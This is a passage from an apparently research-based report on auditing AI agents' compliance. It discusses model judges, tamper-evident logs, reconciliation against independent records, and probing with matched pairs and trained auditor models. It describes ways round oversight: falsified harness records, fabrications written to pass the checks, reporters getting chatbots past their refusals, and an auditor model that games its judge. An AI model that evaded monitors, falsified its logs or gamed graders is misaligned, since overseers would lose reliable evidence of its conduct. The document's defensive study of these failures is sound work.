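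Newer judges may keep better track. The first comparison also favours the temporal monitor in one respect. The researchers produced the verdicts they counted as correct by running the same monitor with perfect labels, so a mistake in translating the English rule into a formula would not have counted against it. With that caveat, the division of labour makes sense for the airline.

### How accurate are model judges?

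To check a rule such as "discloses no identifying information", a person or a model has to read all the recorded activity. The accuracy of model judges varies so much between studies that no single figure would help an airline choose one.

The lowest results come from small models. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, a program that scores a chatbot's replies against regulatory criteria while people are using the chatbot. Its judges are models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, which run on a laptop to keep data in-house. The test used 49 annotated cases on criteria such as transparency and data privacy, each with four yes-or-no questions. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, the four judges agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing.

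Reordering the questions changed a judge's agreement on one criterion by as much as 25 percentage points. Some judges wrote a reason that correctly described a violation and then marked the reply as compliant. The least accurate of the four judges almost never did this. Its reasons supported its verdicts, but both were often wrong, so a reviewer who chose a judge for its coherent explanations could have chosen this one.

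Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the judges and measure agreement, so the gain is probably overstated. With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error could be close to 30 points either way. These results don't apply directly to large models.

Stronger judges do much better on short, well-defined questions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, given a dialogue and the relevant policy facts, agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time on whether an agent had lied. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.815. The human consensus rejected 9.3% of the model's findings that an agent had lied. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared judge and human decisions on whether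 a single reply fitted a described violation. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%).

An airline could copy the deception study's method of choosing a judge. The researchers fixed the grading prompt before anyone labelled the second half of their 60 test items. They then required a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on both halves, and only two models passed.

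Long logs are harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human labels on 200 samples of coding agents' work. Agreement was strong on narrow checks, such as file reading and resource use, but weak on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because the judge had to track every action through a long log. Much newer models still have this problem. Hua and colleagues report that a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agreed with people on 24 of 30 cases from ClawsBench, one of their task collections, but the kappa was only 0.14. That implies chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, which happens when nearly all the cases have the same label.

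On a larger test, accuracy seems to level off near 90%. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 pairs, each containing a policy and a web agent's log. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 89.8% correctly, and a 4-billion-parameter model they trained for the task reached 90.1%. People who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time, so the labels may be too unreliable to measure higher accuracy. Most of the trained model's errors were missed violations, often of cumulative rules such as a spending limit.

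Filters trained to detect harmful content did not transfer to this task. Llama Guard 4 scored 42.4%, the same as a program that calls every log a violation.

A judge can also make mostly one kind of error. When Mishra and colleagues had people check their judge's work, the judge had flagged 77% of the cases, while the people flagged 20%. The judge had raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. They then rescored all their results with fixed checks. A judge that misses so few violations could still be useful as a first screen, but a violation rate computed from its uncorrected flags would be nearly four times too high.

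### Checking stored logs against a new rule

Alamdari and colleagues note that any live monitor can also audit a stored log by processing the events in order as if they were arriving now. Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules for live monitoring and log auditing, but check "eventually" rules only after the run has ended.

Auditing old logs takes a lot of computation when the rules change. Suppose the airline decides in December that the assistant should never have emailed an itinerary to an address the customer had not mentioned. A model judge would have to reread every conversation since the assistant's launch, and do so again for the next new rule. To reduce this computation, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tried having a language model read each log once, without being given any policy, and write a factual summary called a *ledger*. A second model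 later checks each new policy against the ledger alone.

They tested this on 900 logs from three collections of agent tasks. They measured AUC, the probability that a violating log gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, where 0.5 is chance. On office-style tasks with policies that combine several facts, a 12-billion-parameter model reading ledgers scored 0.777. The same model scored 0.706 when it reread the full logs, and a 31-billion-parameter model scored 0.713. Most of the advantage came from one policy that, much like the airline's, prohibited emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

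Checking eight policies separately with the ledger took about a fifth of the tokens that rereading took, including those used to write the ledger. For one policy, the ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading. If an organisation knows all its policies in advance, it can put them in one prompt, which removes most of the saving.

The ledgers failed where the writer had left out what a later policy needed:

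- **Long outputs.** When agents operated a computer, the evidence lay in file contents and command results. Ledgers scored 0.770 and full logs 0.896.
- **Message contents.** On two policies that turned on judgment, such as whether an email revealed private information, ledgers trailed by 0.127.
- **Who acted.** In a telecoms setting where customers could also use tools, ledgers often recorded an action without saying whose it was, which caused false alarms.
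- **Amounts.** One ledger format collapsed ten purchases into a single line and lost the price that a spending rule depended on.

Where the logs recorded the arguments of each call, a plain script that listed the calls worked better than a ledger for policies about a single action. But the script omitted the user's messages and was no better than chance on policies that combined several facts. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the full logs as well as the ledger, since later checks can't use facts that the ledger leaves out.

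### Live monitoring and prediction

A live monitor can alert staff while there is still time to reverse a charge. It can also try to predict a violation. Alamdari and colleagues had the model generate several possible continuations of the conversation and ran the monitor on each. They estimated the risk as the share of continuations that reached a violation within the next three steps. When the risk passed a threshold, their program intervened, for example by reminding the model of the rule it was likely to break or by choosing the safest of five candidate outputs. In every combination of model and setting they tested, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

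The method samples the booking assistant's continuations as if no further input arrived after the first step, but the risk of an unconfirmed charge depends largely on what the customer writes next. To account for this, the airline would also have to simulate customers' messages.

Wen and colleagues tested prediction from partial logs, but their accuracy figures make the results look better than they are. Their trained model classified 91% of cases correctly from the first action alone and 82% from the first five. They suggest that accuracy fell with more information because harmless intermediate steps dilute the early signals. A simpler explanation is that they relabelled the shortened logs, and few one-step logs contain a violation, so a model that rarely reports violations would still score well on them. Llama 3.2 3B, which missed most violations in the complete logs, also scored 91% on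 the first action.

### From a flag to a recorded finding

Reviewers have to read the flagged conversations, and there may be many. On the office-style tasks, the ledger method caught 60% of violations with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. If the airline's checker did equally well on 3,000 conversations a day, three of which contained a violation, reviewers could receive about 300 false alarms and two real cases each day. At two minutes each, these would take about ten hours to read. The airline could reduce this work by using the judge only on conversations that include a payment or an email, which a fixed predicate can select.

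A flag can also have no effect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's food-and-drink ordering agent, which must get a confirmation before it places an order. The model judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 generated conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the contents of the cart. The judge's scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 were filed under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the scores, and it passed all 220.

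In a batch of 100 conversations from the same programme, human readers confirmed 23 defects and the software flagged none. In another batch, the software caught two of nine recurring problems. The "one in five" in the title therefore reflects how the company had connected its tools at least as much as what the judge could detect. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend adding the missing categories so that notes can reach someone who will act on them.

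Human reviewers also make mistakes. In a third batch, they raised 147 suspected issues, and a second pass designed to refute each one confirmed only 85. The final record should therefore contain the original flag and the reviewer's verdict and reasons. It should also include the policy and checker versions, because a later audit may have to establish whether the checker could not detect a missed violation or a reviewer dismissed it.

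Flags don't show which violations the checkers missed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing each monitor on artificial failures before relying on it, and keeping the traces afterwards so that people can find the failures it missed. The airline could insert a few invented traces with unconfirmed charges each week, and have someone read a random sample of the conversations that no checker flagged.

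## Whether the log is intact and complete

A checker is reliable only if the log it reads is accurate and complete. Suppose the booking assistant charges a customer $400 without a confirmation. Someone could later change the amount in the log or delete the entry. The software might also have failed to log the charge, or have logged a confirmation that the customer never gave.

*Log integrity* means nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. *Log completeness* means the log contains every event it should. *Fidelity* means each entry was true when the software wrote it. Cryptography protects integrity well and with little overhead, but checking completeness and fidelity requires evidence from outside the log.

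### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A *hash function* turns any data into a number of fixed length, called a *hash*. The same data always give the same hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers an entry and also the hash before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, uses the standard form:

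hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is entry number j, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

A toy hash shows the effect. It starts at 500 and, for each charge, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the charge amount and keeps the last three digits. The log contains four charges, and someone later changes the second from $400 to $40.

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
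|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge of $90 | 590 | 590 |
| 2. Charge of $400, changed to $40 | 690 | 330 |
| 3. Charge of $120 | 510 | 350 |
| 4. Charge of $60 | 870 | 910 |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the forger also replaces the stored 690 with 330, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To get rid of it, the forger has to replace every later hash, and the chain then ends in 910 instead of 870. (The toy function would miss a change from $400 to $1,400, which has the same last three digits. SHA-256 has no such known weakness.)

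In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) randomly altered 2,000 hash-chained logs by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries, and the verification program detected every change. The design guarantees this, so the test mainly shows that the code works. Even an inserted entry with the correct previous hash is detected, because the genuine entry after it still contains the hash of the entry that used to precede it.

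A hash chain alone doesn't reveal that entries have been cut off the end. Without the $60 charge, the example log has three entries and ends in 510, and every hash is correct. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening software for genetic design, states that any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone missed edits and deletions only at the last entry.

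### Signatures, checkpoints and Merkle trees

A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and anyone with the matching public key can check. If the airline's software signs each log entry, an intruder without the secret key cannot forge an entry. But the airline has the key, so it can rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

An outside *checkpoint* guards against this. The software regularly sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone the airline does not control. If the checkpoint is "4 entries, 870", a log that ends in 910 or has only three entries fails the comparison. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that a log shorter than its checkpoint always fails this comparison. Hua and colleagues let the customer hold the checkpoint. If the provider's stored trace lacks a record that the checkpoint covers, their verifier rules against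 the provider, even if a crash caused the loss.

Published checkpoints also expose a provider that forks its log, keeping two versions for two audiences. Each version passes every test of its own hashes. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks, only comparison with the checkpoints detected them, and it detected every one.

Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten. Bindschaedler and colleagues published a checkpoint to a public blockchain after every 100 events. At one event a second, that would leave a window of 100 seconds. They put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network.

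A *Merkle tree* lets an auditor verify one entry without seeing the others. The software hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the *root*, is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the provider discloses that entry, d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor computes the root and compares it with the published one. The same proof for a log of 12,400 charges would take 14 hashes. The lender could use this method to show that one applicant's record was in its sealed log without revealing anyone else's.

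Few agent systems have any of these protections. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on four levels (unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed). It found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

### Why a signed log cannot prove that it is complete

Zhao and colleagues extend their argument about two versions of November with identical records to signed and chained logs. Applied to the airline, it runs as follows:

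1. The software computes every hash, signature and checkpoint from the entries in the log.
2. An event that nobody recorded adds no entry, so it changes no hash, signature or checkpoint.
3. A log that shows only proper charges therefore looks the same, signatures included, whether or not the assistant also made an unconfirmed charge and did not record it.
4. As with an unsigned log, an auditor who reads nothing else can only return "undecidable".

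Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the argument makes no assumption about its strength. But the conclusion holds only if the extra charge could happen without changing any independent record the auditor reads, as step 3 assumes. An auditor who has the card processor's list of charges would find the extra charge.

Missing entries can also distort a statistical check. The lender approved 1,680 of group B's 4,000 applications, and its approval-rate ratio was 0.70. If 500 of group B's refusals never reached the log, the recorded approval rate would be 48% and the ratio exactly 0.80. The lender would seem to comply, and the signatures on the remaining entries would all still verify.

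### Can sequence numbers or protected hardware close the gap?

Numbered entries can reveal a loss that occurs after the software has assigned the number. For example, a log that jumps from 50 to 52 is missing an entry. But if the software never records a charge, it gives number 51 to the next event, and the numbering shows no gap.

Sequence numbers are more useful when a separate recorder assigns them. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose, but have not built, separate recorders called witnesses at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers everything that passes through it, so a later deletion leaves a visible gap. They acknowledge that an action through a channel without a witness leaves no gap. They therefore propose that the provider publish, before the system starts, a list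 of the channels it records and the known channels it does not. Investigators could then tell whether a record is missing or was never meant to be kept.

Another objection is that hardware could let an outsider check that nobody has disabled the recording. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls inside one, but they leave this to future work and note that a stolen signing key would defeat the check.

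Even with sound hardware, the statement covers only what passes through the gateway. If the assistant can also reach the card processor through the airline's web server, charges made that way won't appear in the log. The airline could make such charges much harder by giving the payment credentials only to the gateway. The protection would then depend as much on who holds the credentials as on the hardware.

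### A test with 28 falsified records

Keeping a log outside the agent's own software is a stronger answer because it challenges step 3 directly. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents. They modified the aider harness to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model hadn't written, saying that all the tests had passed. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 records because it was computed from whatever the harness wrote.

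A separate process kept a second log, the ledger, of all traffic between the harness and the model, every program that started, and every file that changed. Searching for ledger items missing from the harness's record found all 14 omissions, and searching for items in the record that were missing from the ledger found all 14 fabrications.

Dai and colleagues describe this as their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the matching rules before collecting 84 new runs. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

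They also gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A one-line fix that let each ledger item match only once stopped all 50 attempts in a second round.

Careful reading detected altered records much less reliably than the ledger did. On 115 pairs of records, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

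The ledger needs to record actions as well as messages. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so the log contained the same false result the model saw. The ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A card processor's record would expose a false "payment successful" message in the same way.

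These tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. A single operator ran them all and could have rewritten the ledger, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger.

### Reconciling records in both directions

Comparing a log with an independent record is called *reconciliation*, and it has to go both ways. For the airline, each direction can reveal a different problem:

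- **A charge on the processor's list but not in the assistant's log.** The log may be incomplete, or someone else may have used the same payment account.
- **A charge in the log but not on the processor's list.** The payment may have failed after the tool reported success, or the entry may be false.
- **A charge in both, with different amounts.** At least one record is wrong.

A mismatch therefore needs an explanation before it counts as a finding. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent summarises and emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Before the agent sends each email, a signed-in person must approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The agent writes its own log,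 an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration records no emails |
| B | The server recorded a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | This email complies |
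| C | The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email breaks the policy and contradicts the March claim |
| D | The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | The fourth email is undecidable |

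In state C, the approval is a click recorded by the agent's own interface, but the policy requires a grant from a server that the agent does not control. In state B, the agent's log matches the server and gateway records, but this confirms the record of only one email.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature, but reconciliation reveals an email missing from it. People can use the same account, so nobody can yet tell who sent the email. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

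The gateway in this example belongs to the firm, but Zhao and colleagues count it as independent because a different team runs it and the agent's team cannot alter its log. That is reasonable for an internal review, but an outsider who distrusts the whole firm would want a record from another company.

Some events leave no obvious independent record. Unlike an approval, for example, a loan refusal produces no bank transfer. But the lender requests a credit file for each applicant, so the credit bureau's list of requests could reveal applications missing from the log. Where no such list exists, a monitor can at least send its own test cases and check whether they appear in the log.

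### Gaps that nobody intended

Missing records often have ordinary causes. The unmodified SWE-agent harness accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies of this or a similar kind in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, yet the saved records looked orderly.

Many systems also answer first and store the record afterwards, which keeps them fast. Hua and colleagues note that records waiting in their software's memory can disappear if the machine crashes. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) notes that the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule-checking program, drops its oldest entries when its buffer is full. It also cites the developers of a gateway for language models, who reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in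 live use.

A system spread over several machines can lose a record in more places. The lender's scoring software may keep working while the network connection to its log database is down or the database is out of space. A retry may also deliver the same message twice, which produces two entries for one decision. Shaw therefore gives each request a unique number and checks for duplicates as well as losses.

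### Storing the record before acting

To keep a crash from losing records, a system can store each record before releasing the answer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents software that returns a signed receipt with each policy decision. The receipt states whether the record is *durable*, meaning the computer has confirmed writing it to permanent storage. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record.

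Waiting for storage makes the software much slower. On an Apple M4 Pro with four workers, Beshane measured about 27,200 requests a second and a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds without the wait. With it, the software handled about 242 requests a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Extra workers did not help, because the software stores records one at a time to preserve their order.

This overhead hardly matters for the airline, because at 3,000 conversations a day with ten tool calls each, the assistant makes only about one call every three seconds. The same design would be harder to use in a payment network.

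Shaw tested whether such a design survives failures. The system checks each tool call against a policy and stores its decision in a hash chain before returning it. If it cannot store the decision, it returns none. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected the system's components in 13 ways, running each fault five times and the system without faults five times. All 125,112 decisions that clients received were in the chain.

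Shaw then set the database to confirm writes before they were on disk, and crashed it in five more runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in all, but every chain still passed verification. Only reconciliation with the clients' own records revealed the losses.

The zero in the main test is less conclusive than one might expect from 125,112 decisions. Shaw points out that the danger is concentrated in the moments around each fault, and most faults occurred only five times. The tests ran on one laptop and did not include a power failure. They also assumed that every tool call went through the system, so they don't cover calls that bypass it.

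Because the system stores each decision before sending the answer, the chain contained 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second deadline that the client software normally applies. An entry that allows a charge is therefore not proof that the charge took place.

The airline also must choose what happens when the system cannot record anything. A strict setting refuses the action. A lenient one lets it proceed and writes a *gap marker*, a separate note that the action ran without a recorded decision. The strict setting suits payments, while a fare search could use the lenient one. Shaw ran 17,810 calls through the client software, some of them during crashes. No call under the strict setting ran without a recorded permission, and every call under the lenient setting left a decision or a marker. Sixty-five left both, because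 the client gave up waiting just before the system stored its decision. An auditor who adds up decisions and markers would count those calls twice.

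## Testing a live system with chosen inputs

Even a complete log covers only what customers happened to do. If nobody has asked an airline's booking assistant for ten seats since the last software update, the log can't show whether the assistant still enforces its passenger limit. A monitor can test this by sending a probe that asks for ten seats.

### The parts of a probe

A usable probe has six parts. The table gives an invented example for each system.

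| Part | Booking assistant | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy | No charge before the customer confirms the itinerary and price | An applicant's college must not affect the decision |
| Input | A scripted customer asks for a fare, writes "that sounds nice", then asks about baggage | Two applications, identical except for the college |
| Expected result | No charge | The same decision on both |
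| Interface | The public chat window | The online application form |
| Checker | A program that looks for a charge in the tool-call log and on the card processor's list | A program that compares the two decisions |
| Clean-up | Release any held seat and refund any charge | Withdraw both applications and mark them as tests in the records |

As with the decision rule of an auditable claim, the monitor should write down the expected result beforehand.

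The checker may need an assistant's tool calls as well as its replies, because a transcript can leave out what the assistant did. In one test of a simulated booking assistant built by Mishra and colleagues, a tester asked for a flight without giving a departure airport. The assistant correctly asked for the airport, but it also called the search tool with that required field empty.

### The origins of outside probing

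In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the *audit study* to detect racial discrimination in housing. Testers take part in a process they suspect is unfair and compare how it treats them. Researchers later applied the method to hiring by sending employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted it to online platforms and described five kinds of audit, three of which are forms of active probing.

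| Audit type | What the auditor does | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's algorithm | No |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their searches and results | No |
| Scraping audit | Has a program send repeated requests and save the responses | Yes |
| Sock puppet audit | Has programs pose as users, often through false accounts | Yes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Has paid or volunteer testers use the platform as instructed | Yes |

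Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much, because harmful behaviour may arise only when an algorithm meets particular data. This concern is stronger for a model with learned parameters. They also noted that scraping, as they defined it, involves no random assignment, so its results rarely show what caused a difference. Sock puppets let the auditor control the inputs, but they preferred crowdsourced audits, mainly for legal reasons.

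The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much to the estimate. Investigators probe the lender's model to reach a conclusion about one company, which has more reason to resist than any of those landlords did.

### Fixed tests repeated on a schedule

The simplest design sends the same inputs at regular intervals. The airline could run 100 scripted conversations every night, including several in which the customer never confirms. Because the scripts stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the system or the data it draws on. A single changed answer may be due to chance, so each script should run several times.

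The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good used this design before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Its researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, covering 63 close races.

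Stored answers can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated when writing the questions. On October 20, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data, and researchers searched the answers they had already collected. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of those answers quoted a Wedgewood poll, and that they appeared on 83 of the 85 days of collection. Such an archive can also help show when a provider has replaced its model.

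Fixed tests need maintenance. For example, the expected answer to a question about baggage fees becomes wrong when an airline changes its fees. Fixed tests also cover only the failures their writer thought of, and a provider may learn to recognise them.

### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two inputs that differ in one attribute. Suppose the lender has promised that an applicant's college will not affect its decisions. The monitor writes 1,000 fictitious applications and submits each one twice, once naming a college whose former students rarely default and once naming one whose former students often do.

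| | High-default college: approved | High-default college: refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-default college: approved** | 520 pairs | 46 pairs |
| **Low-default college: refused** | 14 pairs | 420 pairs |

The two decisions agree in 940 pairs. In the other 60, called *discordant pairs*, only one version gets the loan. If the lender's software always returns the same decision for the same application, each discordant pair is a violation on its own, since only the college could have changed the outcome.

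The 14 pairs that favoured the high-default college also count as breaches of the lender's promise. An auditor who compared only the approval rates, 56.6% and 53.4%, would see a gap of 3.2 percentage points and miss that the college had changed 6% of the decisions. If the discordant pairs had split evenly, 30 in each direction, the two rates would have been equal, although the lender would have broken its promise just as often.

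The direction of the split matters if the policy forbids only putting applicants from high-default colleges at a disadvantage. If the software favoured neither kind of college, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way. A split at least as uneven as 46 to 14 would then occur about once in 24,000 such tests.

A language model might refuse an application that it approved a minute earlier. To measure how often this happens, the monitor can submit some applications twice without changing them. If 5% of these identical pairs got different decisions, noise would account for about 50 discordant pairs in every 1,000. Noise alone would still not explain why most of the disagreements went in the same direction.

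The choice of applicants affects the result. A college might lower every score slightly without moving a strong applicant below the cut-off, so pairs of strong applicants would still receive the same decision. Pairs of borderline applicants receive different decisions more often, but the share of changed decisions among them is a poor estimate of the share among real applicants. A monitor that can see the scores should compare those as well.

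Software can match pairs of inputs more closely than older audits could match human testers, who, as Sandvig and colleagues note, always differ in more ways than the one under study. But an auditor cannot use matched pairs, or the simplest counterfactual rule, to learn about an attribute that the model never receives.

Matched pairs also test a different rule from the lender's approval-rate policy. In the table, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.94, well above four-fifths, while the ratio between the lender's real groups is 0.70. Both figures can be correct because real applicants from the two groups differ in many inputs.

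### Inputs whose answers must be related

Often nobody knows the right answer to a test input, such as the exact score a particular applicant deserves. The monitor may still be able to check whether the answers to two inputs are related as they should be. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. Matched pairs are the special case in which the two answers must be equal.

| Change to the input | Required relation |
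|---|---|
| Raise the applicant's income and leave everything else alone | The score does not fall |
| Write the applicant's date of birth in another format | The score stays the same |
| Add "non-stop flights only" to a flight search | Every flight in the new results was also in the old ones |
| Ask about refunds in Spanish instead of English | The assistant states the same refund rule |

If f is the scoring model, x an application and x′ the same application with a higher income, the first relation is:

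f(x′) ≥ f(x)

The voting study included a test of this type, which did not require knowledge of the correct voting rules. Gardner reports that 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Two wrong answers can satisfy the relation. An assistant that misstates the refund rule in the same way in both languages would pass. The relation can also have legitimate exceptions. Two tickets may cost more than twice as much as one if only one seat is left at the lowest fare. And a broken relation is a violation only if some policy requires the relation to hold. A score that falls when income rises probably indicates a fault in the model, but the lender's rulebook may not mention it.

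### Adaptive conversations

Some violations appear only after several exchanges, and provoking them requires choosing each message based on the last reply. Reporters at NPR, the US public broadcaster, did this for a November 2026 story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), they posed as three invented New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, so a script that stopped at the first refusal would have passed them all. The reporters got past most of the refusals by writing that they were in a hurry, and within two or three prompts four of the chatbots had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter.

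Mishra and colleagues trained a language model, the *auditor*, to do this kind of search. Their simulated booking assistant has eight tools. Four look up information, and the others hold, book, change or cancel a flight. The 20 policies cover business rules, safety, privacy and operations. The tools use a database of 643 flights, 46 of them cancelled, and four destinations that the assistant must never book. The researchers deliberately left edge cases vague in the assistant's instructions, so the number of failures doesn't show how often commercial assistants fail.

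The assistant ran on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which the researchers kept unchanged. The auditor was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. It saw a customer scenario and the chat, as an ordinary customer would, but not the assistant's instructions, tool calls or database. Checkers read the full trace. Training repeated these steps:

1. At one point in a conversation, the auditor writes four candidate messages.
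2. Each candidate continues as a separate conversation for three turns.
3. The checkers score each continuation. Breaking a policy earns points according to its severity, with half credit the second time and none after that. The auditor also earns points for reaching steps such as a booking, for finding rarely broken policies and for sounding like a customer.
4. The training program adjusts the auditor to make high-scoring messages more likely.

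Sounding like a customer earns points because a violation that no customer could plausibly trigger is of little interest. An early version without strong rewards for this wrote messages of more than 130 words and often stopped writing as a customer.

The researchers then gave each tester 50 new conversations of up to eight exchanges and measured *coverage*, the share of the 20 policies that the assistant broke at least once. The original scores relied partly on the model judge, which had raised many false alarms, so the table also gives scores from fixed checks alone.

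| Tester | Coverage, original scoring | Coverage, fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | – | 5% |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 35% | 35% |
| Same model, shown example conversations | – | 45% |
| Best trained auditor | 60% | 55% |
| Fixed scripts written with knowledge of what triggers each policy | – | 55% |
| 30-billion-parameter model playing a cooperative customer | – | 60% |

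The policy of getting confirmation before changing a booking dropped out on rescoring. With one training method, the judge's reports of this violation rose from 133 to 302 during training, but the fixed check confirmed none. The auditor had learned to draw out replies that the judge wrongly flagged as violations.

The last two rows weaken the case for adaptive testing, despite the gap between 55% and 5%. Scripts did just as well when their writer knew what would trigger each violation, although they found fewer violations in total. An airline testing its own assistant would have some of that knowledge. The cooperative customer, who just tried to complete a booking, covered one more policy than the best trained auditor, which Mishra and colleagues advise reading as a tie. A sensible airline would try good scripts and simulated ordinary customers before paying to train an auditor.

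The comparison of 35% with 60% also mixes the effect of training with a change of model. A separate experiment on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, avoided this by testing one 9-billion-parameter model before and after training. The untrained model found violations of two of the ten policies, and the trained model found violations of three. The number of violations in 50 conversations rose from 13 to 29, which is better evidence that training helped. The auditor trained on the Qwen assistant also covered 40% of the policies on an assistant that used a Gemma model, without further training, compared with 5% for the fixed scripts.

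Some policies went untested because more than 90% of the assistant's tool calls were searches. Across the evaluations of three trained auditors, it booked only seven flights and cancelled none. In one conversation the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the assistant never tried to book them, so the passenger limit was never tested. A report of the results should therefore separate the policies that the assistant obeyed from those that the probes did not test. Mishra and colleagues suggest starting some conversations with a booking already in place, so that a change or cancellation is only one step away.

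### Why coverage is not a violation rate

Coverage is the share of policies broken at least once, not the share of conversations that contained a violation. An assistant that breaks 11 of the 20 policies once each in 50 conversations has the same 55% coverage as one that breaks all 11 in every conversation. Coverage also can't fall as the monitor adds conversations, however rare the violations are. In the original scoring, one trained auditor produced 1,914 violation reports per 100 conversations and covered 55% of the policies, while another produced 836 and covered 60%.

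Counting the test conversations that contain a violation would not give the violation rate among customers either, because the auditor looks for trouble. For a rule that applies in one kind of situation:

violation rate = share of real conversations in which the situation arises × share of those in which the system breaks the rule

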